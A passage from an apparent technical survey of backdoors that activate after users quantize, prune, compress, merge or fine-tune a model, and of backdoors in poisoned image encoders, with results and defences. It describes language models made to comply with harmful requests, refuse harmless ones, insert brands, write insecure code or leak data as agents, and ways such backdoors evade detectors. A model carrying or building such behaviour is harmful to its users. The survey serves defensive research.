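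GGUF also brings in a third party. Because k-quants take more computing, volunteers often quantize popular models and upload the results. These volunteers are honest, and the attacker has no control over them. But people who download the quantized file may never see the original, and a clean scan of the original would falsely reassure them.

### Backdoors without a trigger

The brand, refusal and insecure-code attacks don't need a trigger in the input. Once somebody quantizes the model, it misbehaves on ordinary requests from anyone. These attacks therefore don't fit the usual definition of a backdoor, in which the attacker activates the hidden behaviour with a particular input.

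Hong and colleagues built similar attacks on image classifiers. One of their ResNet18 networks was 93.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 at full precision but 10.0% accurate at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. In another, accuracy on one class fell from 98.9% to zero at 8 bits, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at about 92%.

Some researchers widen the definition to include these cases. Egashira and colleagues treat quantization itself as the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models*, coined the term "behavior backdoor" for a model that becomes malicious when somebody performs a certain operation on it, regardless of the inputs it then receives.

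Trigger inversion makes little sense for an attack without an input trigger, even on the quantized model, but ordinary testing of that model can reveal the attack if the tests cover the right behaviour. People would soon notice a chatbot that keeps mentioning the same restaurant chain, while insecure code could go unnoticed for a long time. The image classifiers that require both quantization and a white square are harder to catch, because they pass ordinary tests at any precision.

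### GPTQ, AWQ and malicious adapters

GPTQ and AWQ, two other popular methods for quantizing language models, use sample text to decide how to round the weights. GPTQ adjusts some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others, and AWQ scales the weights to protect those that matter most for the sample text. This makes it harder for an attacker to predict the quantized weights.

When Egashira and colleagues tried their method on GPTQ with a small model, the share of code without security flaws fell from 96.0% to 42.6% after quantization, but the brand attack failed, with the brand appearing in only 1.1% of answers. The pattern was the same for HQQ, another format. Later work has made more progress, and *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF that uses outliers, which are weights much larger than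 the others in their block.

Their own attack covers GPTQ and AWQ without changing the model's weights. Developers often customise a language model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. The adapter comes as a separate file, so a company might take its main model from a source it trusts and an adapter from a stranger. The company then quantizes the main model but usually not the adapter.

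Quantizing a public model changes its weights in a way that anyone can calculate in advance, so an attacker can exploit the change without being able to alter the main model. Li and colleagues trained adapters that behave well with the original weights but make a chosen wrong decision with the rounded ones. The wrong decision applies to a whole category of input and needs no special phrase. A content moderation adapter began to approve requests about a forbidden subject. Another adapter labelled bad financial news as neutral, and a third called the wrong software function.

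With the main model at full precision, the backdoored adapters made the attacker's decision on at most 7.33% of the targeted inputs. The moderation adapter had this highest rate, and a harmless adapter for the same task had the same rate. With the main model under five kinds of 4-bit quantization, including GPTQ and AWQ, the backdoored adapters' rates were between 47.67% and 100%.

The malicious adapters' weights also looked normal. Li and colleagues compared three summary statistics of these weights with those of the harmless adapters they had started from, and found only tiny differences. A defender would not normally have the harmless originals for comparison. Li and colleagues did not try a classifier trained on many examples, a stronger kind of weight analysis.

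### Testing the quantized model

The most direct defence is to test the model in the form it will run in, as Tian and colleagues recommend. MNTD's scores of 89% to 100% on their quantized networks support this advice. The weaker results of Ma and colleagues show that the detector must also work on quantized networks, which many were not designed to do.

STRIP, a detector that checks inputs while the model is running, worked better. It makes many copies of each image, heavily alters each copy, and compares the labels the model assigns. If the labels hardly change, something in the image is probably controlling them. Ma and colleagues found that STRIP could not distinguish triggered images from clean ones at full precision but separated them clearly after quantization.

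A defender who scans the quantized network still faces the usual difficulties of scanning a backdoored model, including that an attacker can choose a kind of backdoor the detector would miss at any precision. Ma and colleagues made one that responds to the trigger only on images from certain classes. It worked 97.5% of the time after quantization, and none of their four detectors found it in the quantized network.

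For adapters, Li and colleagues propose asking the same questions before and after quantization. The defender sorts questions with known answers into groups, such as safe and unsafe requests, and measures how often a correct answer becomes wrong after quantization. If this rate exceeds a limit in any group, the defender rejects the adapter. In repeated trials, this test caught the malicious adapters 99% to 100% of the time. It rejected harmless ones in at most 4% of trials, and in most settings it rejected none.

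The limits were generous, at 50% for two of the three tasks, presumably because quantization alone causes many errors. The method succeeded because each attack affected a whole category of ordinary inputs, and the test questions included that category. It would not catch a backdoor that also needs a secret trigger, since the defender's questions would not contain the trigger. It might also miss an attack on a narrower category that made up only a small part of its group.

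### Adding noise before rounding

The attack depends on each weight rounding to a particular value, so a defender can try to disrupt it by adding noise to the weights before quantizing them. In the toy example, adding 0.2 to both published weights gives 2.6 and −1.4, which round to 3 and −1. A stop sign with the sticker then scores 2, and the network answers "stop". A real network has millions of weights, so the noise has to change how enough of them round to break the backdoor without damaging the network's other behavior.

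Ma and colleagues tested this on two CIFAR-10 networks. A little random noise moved many weights to the next whole number on the grid, and attack success fell while accuracy hardly changed. When they added more noise, the backdoor came back. Even more noise destroyed both the backdoor and the network's accuracy. They explain these results by describing the published network as a backdoored network plus a fragile correction that hides the backdoor. In their account, moderate noise destroys the correction but leaves the backdoor, which withstands more noise.

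Hong and colleagues added noise about as large as the rounding errors to their networks, but the trigger still succeeded about 99% of the time after quantization. Their training had used several grids at once, so the backdoor may depend less on exact rounded values. The size of the noise may also have been in the range where the backdoor returns.

Egashira and colleagues found that adding noise to language models could restore the security of the code they wrote to the original model's level. One model needed ten times as much noise as another, and the larger amount noticeably harmed the abilities of the model that needed less. There is no rule yet for choosing the amount in advance, so the researchers measured code security at several noise levels. A defender can do this only for a behaviour they already suspect.

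### Changing the rounding or the format

A user can also choose a different rounding method. Hong and colleagues tested three methods designed to reduce quantization errors, and two left the backdoor working about 99% of the time at 8 bits and 71% at 4 bits. The third, OMSE, cut attack success to about 25%, but most of that reduction came from an optional step that limits unusually large values inside the network. Without that step, attack success was 88%.

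Using a format that the attacker didn't expect is more promising. If the user of the toy network rounds to the nearest half instead of the nearest whole number, the published weights become 2.5 and −1.5. A stop sign with the sticker then scores 1, so the backdoor stays hidden. When Li and colleagues prepared adapters for NF4 alone, the attack worked at least 91.67% of the time with NF4 and at most 42.67% of the time with the four other methods.

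Attackers can prepare for several formats, and Egashira and colleagues covered nine with one model. Li and colleagues prepared their main adapters for five methods, but these also worked 40% to 78% of the time with other 4-bit tools not used in training. With an 8-bit tool, success fell to 12% to 16%, compared with 0% to 7% for harmless adapters. Finer rounding changes the main model less, so the adapter has less to respond to. But 8-bit quantization is not safe in general, since many of the attacks on image classifiers worked at that precision.

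### Repairing the model

Fine-tuning on trusted data was the most effective repair in these studies. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet18 on a small part of its original training data, and attack success after quantization fell to about 10%, the level of a clean network. Retraining only the last layer was not enough. When they did this to adapt a backdoored network to a new task, the quantized network put 70% of triggered images in a single class, although not the one the attacker had chosen.

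Li and colleagues fine-tuned their malicious adapters with the quantized main model in place, using at most 256 trusted examples for each task. Average attack success rates fell from 75–99% to 0–6%, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the adapter's strength needed no training and worked nearly as well for two of the tasks. For the financial task, it left the attack working 30% of the time and badly damaged the adapter's normal performance.

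Whether this is practical depends on the model. Hong and colleagues point out that someone with the data and computing power to retrain a whole network could have trained a small one from scratch. Repairing an adapter takes much less computing power, but the defender has to do it separately for each quantization setting they use.

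## Can pruning or fine-tuning switch one on too?

After downloading a model, people may also delete some of its weights (pruning), compress its layers, merge it with other models or train it further. If an attacker can roughly predict how such a change will alter the weights, the approach used for quantization should also work here. The attacker would train the model to behave well as published and misbehave after the change. Pruning is the change most similar to the rounding done in quantization. Fine-tuning is much harder to predict because it depends on data that only the user has.

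### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller or faster by deleting the weights that matter least, which are usually the smallest. An attacker can put a backdoor in weights that pruning will keep and hide it with a correction in weights that pruning will delete.

In the toy traffic-sign network, suppose the sticker acts through one large weight of −2 and ten small weights of 0.15 each. A stop sign scores 2 without the sticker and 2 − 2 + 1.5 = 1.5 with it, so the network still outputs "stop". If the user prunes every weight smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, the score with the sticker falls to 0 and the output becomes "speed limit".

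Tian and colleagues tested backdoors activated by pruning on the same image classifiers they used for their quantization attack. Before pruning, the networks classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. After 30% pruning, average attack success was between 89.5% and 99.4%. When the attacker knew only that the user would prune between 30% and 50%, success stayed above 89% except in one case, where it was 65%. On the unpruned CIFAR-10 networks prepared for 30% pruning, MNTD's AUROC was only 52% to 62%. Pruning tools often fine-tune the network during pruning to recover lost accuracy, but the study omitted that step.

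*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind the GGUF attack, extended the idea to language models. It targeted the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running such models. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone. Wanda also uses the strength of the signal each weight usually receives, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. The three methods rank weights similarly enough that the attacker needs only one estimate of which weights will be deleted. In most cases, pruning deleted over 99% of the weights that held the correction.

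These are the success rates for three models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Behaviour | Before pruning | Magnitude, 20% deleted | SparseGPT, 50% deleted | Wanda, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 2.0–9.3% | 92.3–95.7% | 36.0–89.3% | 80.7–93.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.5–2.1% | 92.7–95.5% | 67.8–98.7% | 97.2–98.4% |
| Mentions a chosen brand | 0.1–0.9% | 61.5–94.3% | 34.0–62.1% | 96.6–99.5% |

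SparseGPT activates the attack least reliably, perhaps because its adjustments restore part of the correction. In the worst case for the attacker, the brand appeared in 4.7% of answers.

Wanda and SparseGPT both use sample text to judge which weights are important, so Egashira and colleagues tried using harmful requests paired with refusals as the sample. Compliance with harmful requests fell to 3.7% or less with SparseGPT, though the model lost some general ability, and stayed above 86% with Wanda. Fine-tuning a pruned model on general data didn't help either. Adding examples of refusals brought compliance close to zero within five training steps, but a user would first have to know which behaviour to repair.

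### Low-rank compression and the smallest change that matters

Low-rank compression can also activate a backdoor, as Evans and Tanner (2026) showed in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. Low-rank compression keeps only the first k of them, where k is called the rank. Reducing the last layer of three CIFAR-10 classifiers from rank 10 to rank 8 raised attack success from about 10%, which is chance, to between 96.2% and 98.4%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

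Their results for Phi-2, a small language model, are less convincing because its backdoor was hardly dormant before compression. It already worked 45.5% of the time, and this rose to 86.0% after compression reduced the rank from 2,560 to 1,500. In a version prepared for pruning, the backdoor worked 32.0% of the time before pruning.

Evans and Tanner also worked out how far the weights must move before an answer can change. Their bound uses the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct label and the next highest score:

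size of the weight change ≥ margin / (√2 × L)

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L is the most that the scores can move per unit of weight change. A small weight change cannot overturn a confident answer unless the network is very sensitive to its weights.

For one image, a ResNet18 had a margin of 2.55 and an L of about 564, so the label could change only if the weights moved by at least 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020, which is too little. Pruning 11% exceeded the minimum, but the label didn't change until 17%, so exceeding it doesn't guarantee a change.

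If only one layer changes and the later layers can be run backwards, the smallest weight change needed to switch on the backdoor can be calculated exactly. For a single input, it equals the size of the change needed in the layer's output divided by the size of the layer's input.

Low-rank compression of the last layer changes the margin only through the pieces it discards. Each piece contributes its size multiplied by how strongly the input activates it and by how much it favours one label over the other. The label flips if the total loss is larger than the margin. Compression can therefore leave the labels of clean images unchanged and still activate a backdoor, since the discarded pieces may matter only when the trigger is present.

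Evans and Tanner estimate that compressing Phi-2 to about rank 2,100 would not change its outputs on their test samples. An approximate version of the exact formula puts the limit at about 1,900. The successful attack used rank 1,500, which is below both.

A defender can't yet use these thresholds as a safety certificate. The researchers estimated L at the original weights, but it could be higher somewhere between those and the compressed weights. The bound also applies to one input at a time, and a defender without the triggered inputs can compute it only for clean ones. Whether a backdoor activates depends on the margin for triggered inputs, which an attacker can keep small.

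### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was the most effective repair in the quantization studies, but *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can also be the trigger. The paper's method, FAB (Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors), produces a language model that behaves well when tested but misbehaves after a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. A backdoor that merely survives fine-tuning, by contrast, already works in the published model.

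The attacker doesn't know what data the user will choose, so FAB trains the model against a simulation of the user. It tries to make this sum small:

λ₁ · B(θ) + λ₂ · A(F(θ)) + λ₃ · A(θ + ε)

θ stands for the published weights. B measures how much the published model's answers differ from a clean model's. A is small when a model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour, and F(θ) is the weights after a short simulated fine-tuning on general data. The last term adds random noise ε to the weights to stand in for the kinds of fine-tuning that the simulation leaves out. The λ values balance the three goals. The attack never worked without the simulated fine-tuning, and the noise made it about 2.5 times as successful on average.

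Gloaguen and colleagues tested FAB on Phi-2 and on Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters. They then played the user, fine-tuning each model for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets. The table shows how often the model misbehaved:

| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand, Llama 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
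| Brand, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 1B | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Refusals, Llama 1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not tested |

Clean models almost never mentioned the brand after the same fine-tuning, but they complied with up to 42.7% of harmful requests because fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training even without an attack. The attack therefore accounts for only part of the figures in those two rows.

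The brand and refusal attacks failed when the user fine-tuned on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues' explanation is that such data teaches a model to give plain, helpful answers, which works against both behaviours. Another reason may be that the attacker's simulation also used general instructions. When the researchers tried other datasets in the simulation, the attack did worst when the user fine-tuned on the same dataset.

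They describe FAB as robust to the user's other choices, but their measurements only partly support this. They made nine changes to the training settings, one at a time, for the brand attack on the smallest Llama. With five times as many steps, the brand still appeared in 8.2% to 31.1% of answers, and with two other learning-rate schedules it appeared in 1.0% to 18.8%. In the other six cases, the rate was below 10% on every dataset. It was at most 4.8% with three other learning rates, and between 0.2% and 8.8% with LoRA, a common method that trains an adapter instead of the whole model. An attacker whose model has thousands of users can tolerate many failures, but any one user had a fair chance of escaping this version of the attack.

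The preparation also lowered some test scores, which might put some users off. The Phi-2 with the brand attack lost ten points on a science test, and the larger Llama lost 14 on a programming test. To show that an attacker could still make a model attractive, the researchers built one that beat its original by six points on a test of Galician. After fine-tuning on medical questions, this model mentioned the brand in 92.3% of answers.

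FAB can also hide a backdoor in the usual sense. One model mentioned the brand only if a user had fine-tuned it and the prompt contained a keyword. With the keyword, the rate of brand mentions was 0.1% before fine-tuning and 40.1% to 68.1% afterwards. Without the keyword, it never exceeded 0.4%.

### Larger models and agents

FAB needs a lot of computing power, so its inventors used it only on models with up to three billion parameters. Lee, Patil and colleagues later used it on models with up to seven billion in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026). Three chat models with the backdoor complied with at most 3.0% of harmful requests when published, but with 61.5% to 92.5% after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. A clean copy of one model reached only 9.5% after fine-tuning.

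They also adapted the attack to agents, which are models that call software tools or operate a screen. Each model held three kinds of harmful behaviour, such as sending a user's private information to a stranger, and the same harmless fine-tuning activated all of them. In two tool-using agents, the average rate of harmful actions rose from 1.0% or less to over 97%.

### Exposing a dormant behaviour

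Other changes to the weights can also trigger the behaviour in a model prepared this way, which gives defenders a way to test for it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that quantizing the small Llama to 4 bits made it mention the brand in 91.8% of answers, though quantizing to 8 bits had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. A user could therefore quantize or add noise to a copy of the model and test it before spending money on fine-tuning. The test questions would still have to bring out the behaviour, which is difficult if it also needs a keyword.

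Lee and colleagues propose a defence that works during fine-tuning. The user first records the published model's responses to some harmful requests, which the attacker has had to make safe. Before each training step, the method estimates the step's effect and penalises it if it would make the safe responses less likely. It also checks harmless versions of the same requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. With this defence, the three chat models complied with at most 2.0% of harmful requests, and the agents' average rate of harmful actions was at most 14.2%. The defence would probably not stop a backdoor that inserts an advertisement, because a list of harmful requests gives it nothing to compare.

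### One model prepared for many changes

Each attack so far is built for one kind of change. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization, pruning and merging, in which a user blends the weights of several models derived from the same original. During training, random disturbances that take little compute stand in for each kind of change. The attack succeeded more than 20% of the time in 137 of the 156 combinations of 13 methods, four models and three behaviours. One model that inserted a brand also did so at least 96% of the time after five kinds of compression that its training had not prepared it for, three of them low-rank.

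*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a model whose backdoor stays dormant until someone merges it with harmless models. They prove that such a model's weights must lie close to the edge of the region where it behaves safely. This is almost true by definition, since the limited shift from merging has to carry the weights over that edge, but it fits the fragility that Gloaguen and colleagues observed.

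Zhan and colleagues have evidence that a scanner can't catch every such backdoor by trying one standard disturbance. When they prepared a model for quantization alone, neither pruning nor merging activated the backdoor. In a model prepared only for merging, it stayed dormant under quantization and pruning. The settings of a single method can also affect how often the backdoor activates. Their combined attack inserted the brand in 2% of answers when Wanda deleted 10% of the weights and in 98% when it deleted 30%. With GPTQ, changing the sample text raised the rate from 16% to as much as 95%.

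A clean scan of the downloaded file therefore does not show that a changed version is clean. A site that scans uploads cannot test every changed version, because users choose their own methods, settings and models to merge with, and fine-tune on private data. Users who scan their own version have to repeat the scan whenever they change the model again.

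## Why does a poisoned encoder pass its backdoor to other models?

An encoder is a pretrained network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, that other models can use as input. A company might download an image encoder, train a small road-sign classifier on its features, and deploy the two together. If the encoder has a backdoor, the finished system can have it too, even though the company trained the classifier on clean data. One poisoned encoder can therefore affect many systems that the attacker has never seen.

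### Pretraining without labels

Labelling millions of images by hand is expensive, so developers often pretrain encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. SimCLR, a popular method, makes two altered copies of each image in a batch, for example by cropping and blurring it. It then trains the encoder to give copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. This approach is called contrastive learning.

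The usual measure of how alike two lists of features are is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If s(i, j) is the similarity between copies i and j of the same image, SimCLR tries to make this loss small:

−log [ e^(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(i, k)/τ) ]

The sum covers every copy k in the batch except i itself, so the loss is small when i is much closer to j than to the rest. The constant τ sets how heavily the closest copies count. After enough training, photographs of trucks tend to have similar features, even though the encoder is trained without labels.

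OpenAI's CLIP applies the same idea to 400 million captioned images from the internet. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each image's features are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

Users commonly build a classifier on an encoder in one of two ways. They can freeze the encoder and use labelled images to train a small network, called a head, that turns the encoder's features into labels. With CLIP, they can also use zero-shot classification, which requires no further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and the classifier picks the class whose sentence has features closest to the image's.

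### How BadEncoder plants the backdoor

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) presents an attack for this setting. The attacker is either the company that trained the encoder or someone who republishes an altered copy. They need unlabelled images and at least one "reference image" of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the web. They don't need the user's data or any control over how the user trains the head.

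The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and trains a copy of it, f′, with two aims. The backdoor has to be effective, so a triggered image should have the same features as the reference image. The encoder also has to stay useful, so ordinary images should keep the features they had before. Let x be an image, x ⊕ e the same image with the trigger, r the reference image and s the cosine similarity. The two parts of the objective are:

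effectiveness = −mean s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) − λ₁ · s(f′(r), f(r))

utility = −mean s(f′(x), f(x))

Training minimises effectiveness + λ₂ · utility, where the weights λ₁ (inside effectiveness) and λ₂ balance the terms. The term containing x ⊕ e pulls the encoder's output for triggered images towards its output for the reference image. The term with λ₁ keeps the output for the reference image unchanged, so the user's head still recognises it as a truck. The utility part does the same for all other images.

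A toy encoder with two features shows how this produces a wrong label. Suppose the user has trained a head on clean photographs of trucks and ships, and the head outputs "truck" when the first feature is larger than the second.

| Photograph | Features from the backdoored encoder | Similarity to the reference | Head's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference truck | (1.0, 0.1) | 1 | "truck" |
| Ship | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.20 | "ship" |
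| Ship with the trigger | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.99 | "truck" |

The head is accurate and contains no backdoor. It outputs "truck" because the encoder has given it the features of a truck. Any other head that recognises trucks from these features would make the same mistake, which is how the backdoor reaches models that the attacker knows nothing about.

Jia and colleagues tested each term by leaving it out. With all of them, the attack success rate on a set of small photographs was 99.73%. Without the pull towards the reference image, it was 9.48%, about chance for ten classes. Without the term that holds the reference image in place, it was 59.15%. Without the utility term, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50%, and attack success fell to 9.09% because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

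### Results on several tasks

Jia and colleagues attacked encoders they had pretrained themselves, an encoder Google had pretrained on ImageNet, and CLIP. They kept each encoder frozen and built classifiers on it for traffic signs, house numbers and small photographs from the STL10 dataset. In the table, each pair of figures compares a classifier built on the clean encoder with one built on the backdoored encoder.

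| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.84% → 82.27% | 2.79% → 98.64% |
| | House numbers | 58.50% → 69.32% | 37.53% → 99.14% |
| | STL10 | 76.14% → 76.18% | 10.38% → 99.73% |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | Traffic signs | 76.53% → 78.42% | 5.47% → 98.93% |
| | House numbers | 72.55% → 73.77% | 32.28% → 99.93% |
| | STL10 | 95.66% → 95.68% | 10.24% → 99.99% |
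| CLIP with a trained head | Traffic signs | 82.36% → 82.14% | 5.37% → 99.33% |
| | House numbers | 70.60% → 70.27% | 20.79% → 99.99% |
| | STL10 | 97.09% → 96.69% | 10.00% → 99.81% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.83% → 29.84% | 1.96% → 99.82% |
| | House numbers | 11.73% → 11.16% | 53.55% → 100% |
| | STL10 | 94.60% → 92.80% | 10.08% → 99.96% |

Checking accuracy would not reveal the backdoor. The largest loss in accuracy is 1.8 points, and one backdoored encoder is almost 11 points more accurate than the clean encoder on house numbers, so a user comparing the two might well choose the backdoored one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training helped the encoder with that dataset's cluttered images. The zero-shot result on house numbers means little, because the clean classifier was hardly better than guessing and already gave the attacker's label more than half the time.

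A single encoder can also carry several backdoors. One version had a different trigger for each of the three tasks, and the triggers worked on 93.35%, 100% and 100% of the images that contained them.

The attack depends on the user's classifier recognising the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs. One gave an attack success rate of 99.73%, but the classifier misclassified the other two, which gave rates of 11.64% and 0.23%. An attacker can guard against this by using several reference images at once, which gave a success rate of 99.24%.

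### Does the backdoor survive fine-tuning?

All these classifiers used a frozen encoder, so the backdoored weights never changed. Many users fine-tune the whole network instead, because it often gives better accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on encoders backdoored with BadEncoder. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL10, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time when only the head was trained, but 12.7% of the time after the whole network was trained for one pass through the data. The trigger works about 10% of the time on a clean encoder, so fine-tuning had almost removed the backdoor.

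The backdoor disappeared just as quickly in their other combinations of encoder and task. In one of them, it had worked on only 0.2% of images even with a frozen encoder, although Jia and colleagues had reported 98.51% for the same pair of datasets. A misread reference image could explain the difference.

These were small encoders, and Sha and colleagues fine-tuned them at the learning rate they had used for training. In their separate tests on ordinary backdoored classifiers, a low learning rate could leave the backdoor in place after 100 passes, while a high one removed it in a single pass. Someone who fine-tunes an encoder at a very low learning rate to preserve what it has learned may therefore preserve more of the backdoor too.

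An attacker can also prepare for a user who fine-tunes the whole network. *Poison-then-Hide* describes an encoder whose backdoor, like those in the previous section, becomes active when the user fine-tunes the encoder. The attacker collects a small labelled dataset for the task they expect and trains the encoder on that task and the backdoor together. The two then rely on the same features, so fine-tuning for the task is less likely to erase the backdoor. The attacker also designs the trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, to work on several simulated fine-tuned copies of the encoder.

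After fine-tuning on satellite photographs, a ResNet-50 encoder classified 92.87% of clean images correctly, and the trigger worked 87.05% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time. That low rate is weak evidence that the backdoor was dormant, because the classifier also got only 2.09% of clean images right before fine-tuning, roughly chance for 45 classes.

The attack also worked when the user's satellite photographs came from a different collection. The trigger changed the label from something else to the attacker's choice on 87.46% of images with ResNet-50, 48.91% with CLIP and 39.74% with DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on images alone. But the attacker has to guess the user's task quite closely. When the attacker prepared an encoder for house numbers and the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the rate was 0.04%. BadEncoder needs only a reference image,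 but it relies on the user leaving the encoder unchanged.

### Poisoning only the training data

An attacker can backdoor an encoder without access to it. Developers collect too many captioned images from the web to check them all, so an attacker can publish their own images for developers to collect. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested this on models with the same design as CLIP, trained on three million captioned images. They added the trigger, a small patch, to a few hundred varied photographs and paired them with captions about the target class.

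Poisoning an image-text model is less direct than poisoning a labelled dataset. With labels, a classifier can fit the poisoned examples only by connecting the trigger to the chosen label. An image-text model can fit them either by moving the image's features towards the caption, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's features towards the image. To discourage the second, the attacker uses many different captions, because moving the features of all of them is harder than learning to respond to one trigger patch.

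With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the dataset, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The average similarity between two triggered images was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary ones. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean images. Attacks that aimed to make a model misread one particular photograph succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned examples in three million.

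The number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the data. Attacks with 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to three million images, though attacks with 75 became less effective in datasets of two million or more. Larger models were easier to poison. The attack always failed on a model with one million parameters, sometimes worked with five million, and always worked with 30 million. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test larger models, so their results do not show how the trend continues.

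This kind of backdoor doesn't always affect a classifier head trained on the encoder's features. Carlini and Terzis found that a model could be vulnerable in zero-shot use when such a head was not, and they did not establish why. One possibility is that the poisoned captions tie the trigger directly to the text features that zero-shot classification uses, while a head trained on clean images may learn different decision boundaries.

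Learning speed is a weaker clue for filtering out poisoned examples in contrastive learning than in ordinary supervised training. Supervised models often learn poisoned examples unusually fast, because a trigger is simpler than the object in the picture. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that a contrastive model has to learn both the trigger and the image's real content from the same poisoned examples, so its loss on them falls at about the same rate as on clean data.

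### Why searching class by class fails

Neural Cleanse searches label by label, and an encoder has no labels. The defender could build a classifier on the encoder and scan that, but must choose a task that includes the attacker's target class. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor that pointed to an image of the digit one, then ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on that encoder. The house-number classifier had an outlier score of 2.18, just above the threshold of 2. The scores for traffic signs and STL10 were 1.49 and 1.23, because neither task has a class for the digit one. A defender who doesn't know the target could try many tasks and still miss the backdoor.

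Neural Cleanse may miss the backdoor even when the classifier's task includes the target class. When Jia and colleagues ran it on three such classifiers, the scores were 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25. In zero-shot use, there is no trained classifier to scan. A defender could write a sentence for each class and search for a patch that leads to each sentence, but they would again have to guess the target.

MNTD did no better. Jia and colleagues tested it on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers, and it was right 50% of the time. They also trained a version on 200 clean and 200 backdoored encoders. It was right 52% of the time, though they tested it on only six encoders. They acknowledge that more training examples might help. Xu and colleagues had used up to 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored examples for ordinary classifiers. Feng and colleagues quote 48 hours for making one backdoored encoder by contrastive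 learning, so making 2,048 one after another would take over 11 years.

### DECREE: searching the features

Feng and colleagues built a detector called DECREE that needs neither labels nor a target task. It uses the fact that a backdoored encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same features. In one such encoder, the average similarity between images was 0.24 without the trigger patch and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same patch raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

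DECREE therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes all images look alike to the encoder, whatever features they end up sharing. As in Neural Cleanse, a mask m sets how much of each pixel the patch covers. If x′ and y′ are two different images with the patch added, and f is the encoder, the search is:

make |m| as small as possible, while keeping mean s(f(x′), f(y′)) > 0.99

It then divides the size of the patch by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. For a backdoor whose trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the image, the search found a patch with a ratio of 0.037. One search covers the whole encoder, so checking small encoders took less than 20 seconds each. Neural Cleanse needed five to ten minutes to check one classifier, plus an hour to train that classifier.

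Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, including versions of CLIP. It detected all but three of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones, with an AUROC of 99.8%. It also worked with images from a different dataset, which matters because companies often keep their pretraining data private.

This test shares some of the trojan benchmarks' assumptions. The triggers were patches, and for attacks that used a reference image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose backdoors worked at least 99% of the time. DECREE failed on two other attacks they tried: CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image, and SSLBackdoor, which worked less than 10% of the time.

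Feng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about DECREE and trains the encoder to keep triggered images less alike. A mild version of this attack reduced its success rate from 99.7% to 93.6%, and DECREE still detected it. A stronger version evaded detection, with a patch score of 0.14, but its backdoor worked only 69.9% of the time. Feng and colleagues count this as a success for the defence because the attacker had to give up some reliability. But a backdoor that passes the scan and works that often could still be useful to an attacker.

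The encoders in *Poison-then-Hide* evaded detection without as large a sacrifice. DECREE flagged none of the five tested before fine-tuning or the five tested after. Their trigger covers the whole image faintly, so a search for a small patch is poorly suited to finding it. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned models but did not rank the attacker's class among the five most suspicious.

### Encoders inside vision-language models

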